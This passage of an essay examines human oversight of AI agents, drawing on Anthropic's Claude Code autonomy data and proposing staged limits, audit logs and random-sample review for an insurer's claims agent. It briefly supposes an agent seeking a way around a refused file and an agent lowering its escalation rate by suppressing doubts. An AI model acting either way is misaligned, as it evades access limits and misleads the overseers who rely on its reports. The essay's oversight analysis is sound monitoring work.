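Claude also limited itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), then to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), get missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval (11%). People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). At least some of those interruptions must have been for things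 Claude should have asked about.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents its customers had built on its models. It estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a person in the loop in some way. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

These estimates are rough because Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Their checks found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower. The researchers also couldn't always tell real actions from tests, or see how single actions combined into longer sequences. All the data came from one company's models, and nearly half the sampled actions were software engineering.

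Another weakness of the figures on experience is that they cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These people may have been unusually trusting from the start. If so, some of the rise from 20% to 40% reflects who kept using the product rather than what they learned.

Newer figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 found that people averaged 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Auto mode has since become the default on most Claude Code plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. New users no longer start by approving each action themselves, so their automatic approvals are weak evidence of trust.

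### Skill or complacency?

Anthropic interprets the pattern as experienced users no longer approving each step, but watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong. That would explain why approvals become automatic while interruptions increase. Data from the company's own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Some of the extra trust was probably deserved, although Claude judged the successes and Anthropic's staff know the tool unusually well.

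Users' trust may be growing faster than the evidence for it. A user who has had 750 sessions without a disaster can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below 0.4% per session. At five sessions a day, that could still mean a disaster every 50 days on average. Her record also includes only the harm she noticed, and a security hole in her code may not show up for a year.

The steady growth in the longest turns is another reason for concern. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. If users had treated each new model as unproven, the longest turns might have shortened after a release until the model had a record of its own. Instead, users seem to have carried over their trust from the old model. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the figure describes only one turn in a thousand across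 a changing population.

More interruptions don't answer the question either. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the study doesn't establish whether they interrupted when something was going wrong. Planting errors in the work of new and experienced users would help answer that. Until someone runs that test, an insurer shouldn't treat an adjuster's growing ease with the agent as evidence that the agent is safe.

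### Should the law require approval of every action?

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. The evidence on approval fatigue supports the first point. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this position, because the agents it sells are worth more to customers if they stop less often.

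The case for mandatory approval is strongest where intervention would come too late. An adjuster watching the agent closely can interrupt a long calculation but can't stop an email it has already sent. A mandate is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a log to see whether someone approved a payment. Whether someone was "in a position to intervene" is about as hard to test as "effective oversight" in the EU's AI Act.

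Software may also be a poor guide to other work. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare code before they release it, and that the move away from approvals may be slower where checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it. An insurance adjuster, for example, can't run a test to find out whether she has read the word "sudden" in a policy correctly.

Utah's mandate avoids much of the friction because it covers one consequential decision per prescription rather than hundreds of small commands, and it ends when the system passes. A permanent mandate could also be narrow. If Anthropic's 0.8% is roughly right, a rule that covered only irreversible actions would produce about eight requests per 1,000 actions, which does not seem excessive. The share would be much higher for an agent that mostly writes to customers, but those are the actions where approval matters.

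### When to tighten the limits

In Utah, limits tighten much faster than they loosen. Nolla needs at least four weeks and a written approval to leave the first stage, but it must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to physician review. An insurer could take the same approach to serious harm. Other reasons to tighten the limits are easier to miss.

A new model version makes the old record weaker evidence, because it comes from a different system, but the insurer doesn't have to start over. It can run both versions on 1,000 old claims and have an adjuster read only those on which they differ, perhaps 30. Old claims can't fully show how the new version will behave at work, such as whether it will look for a way around being refused a file, so the insurer should also move the agent back one stage for a few weeks. The contract should require the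 vendor to announce updates so that the insurer knows when to take these steps.

Each new kind of claim needs its own count, as each group of drugs does at Doctronic. The agent's 5,000 clean claims involving ordinary hoses are not evidence that it can reliably handle claims involving hoses with the staining sealant.

The insurer should also tighten the limits if adjusters begin to overturn more decisions, but it has to allow for chance. Suppose they read a random 200 claims a month and usually overturn four. They would overturn seven or more by chance in about 11% of months, so an alarm set at seven would give more than one false alarm a year. They would overturn nine or more by chance in about 2% of months, or once every four years, so nine is a sensible threshold for returning to full review. Smaller rises that last for several months also deserve attention.

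If adjusters overturn fewer of the agent's decisions, the agent may have improved or the adjusters may have stopped checking. Planting errors helps distinguish the two, because a careful adjuster will still catch them.

Adjusters may also lose their skill, as Bainbridge feared operators of automated plants would, and the threshold formula makes this worse. At the usual prices, if lack of practice lowers an adjuster's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the threshold falls from 85% to 75%, so the agent sends her fewer claims and she gets even less practice. The formula sets the right threshold for the next claim, since her opinion is worth less than before, but an insurer that follows it month after month will end up with nobody who can check the agent.

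To prevent this, the insurer should have each adjuster decide some claims from scratch every month, visit some kitchens, and compare her answers with the best evidence. If her accuracy falls, the insurer should tighten the agent's limits until she or someone else has recovered the skill, because the usefulness of random samples and overturned decisions depends on how well the reviewer judges claims. This costs more than the amount the formula gives, and the insurer should treat the extra as a training expense.

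### What to record, and which claims to reread

For every claim, including those the agent settles alone, the insurer should log the evidence the agent saw, its answer and stated confidence, the versions of the model and the rules, and the reason it did or didn't escalate. If an adjuster reviewed the claim, the log should include her own answer and how long she took. It should also have space to record later events, such as an appeal or a second leak.

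Utah asks companies for monthly safety summaries and for quarterly reports on agreement with physicians, hard stops, escalations and complaints. Outside auditors also examine decision logs with patients' identities removed. Legion must report the renewals its system denies as well as those it accepts, which matters because a wrongful refusal may produce no side effect for anyone to report.

The escalation rate is worth recording but is a bad target, because an agent can lower it by asking about fewer of its doubts. Utah's office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

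Reviewing only the claims that an agent escalates won't uncover errors the agent didn't suspect. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 claims and escalates 100, and adjusters find that its proposed answer was wrong in 20 of them. Those 20 are the only known errors, so escalation appears to have caught them all. Now suppose an adjuster also reads a random 180 of the other 900 claims and finds nine errors. She has read a fifth of them, so the 900 probably contain about 45 errors, and escalation caught only 20 of about 65. An estimate based on nine errors is imprecise, and the true number in the 900 could be anywhere from about 20 to 80, but even 20 would change the insurer's view of the agent.

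The size of the sample matters more than its share of the total. Utah's last stage requires a 10% sample, which is 100 cases if the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month. If all 100 are clean, the error rate could still be up to 3%. If the system writes only 100 prescriptions, the sample is ten cases, and the error rate could be up to 26% even if all ten are clean. A rule that required 10% or 100 cases, whichever is larger, would avoid this problem.

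The insurer can check a larger share of the claims where an error would do the most harm, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates total errors. Suppose adjusters read half the refusals and find eight errors, and read a tenth of the payments and find three. Multiplying the first count by two and the second by ten gives estimates of 16 wrong refusals and 30 wrong payments. Without this correction, the insurer would conclude that wrong refusals were more common.

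Software should choose the sample at random after the agent has finished, so that neither the agent nor the adjuster can influence which claims it includes. To avoid automation bias, the adjuster should get these claims mixed in with the escalated ones and without the agent's answer.
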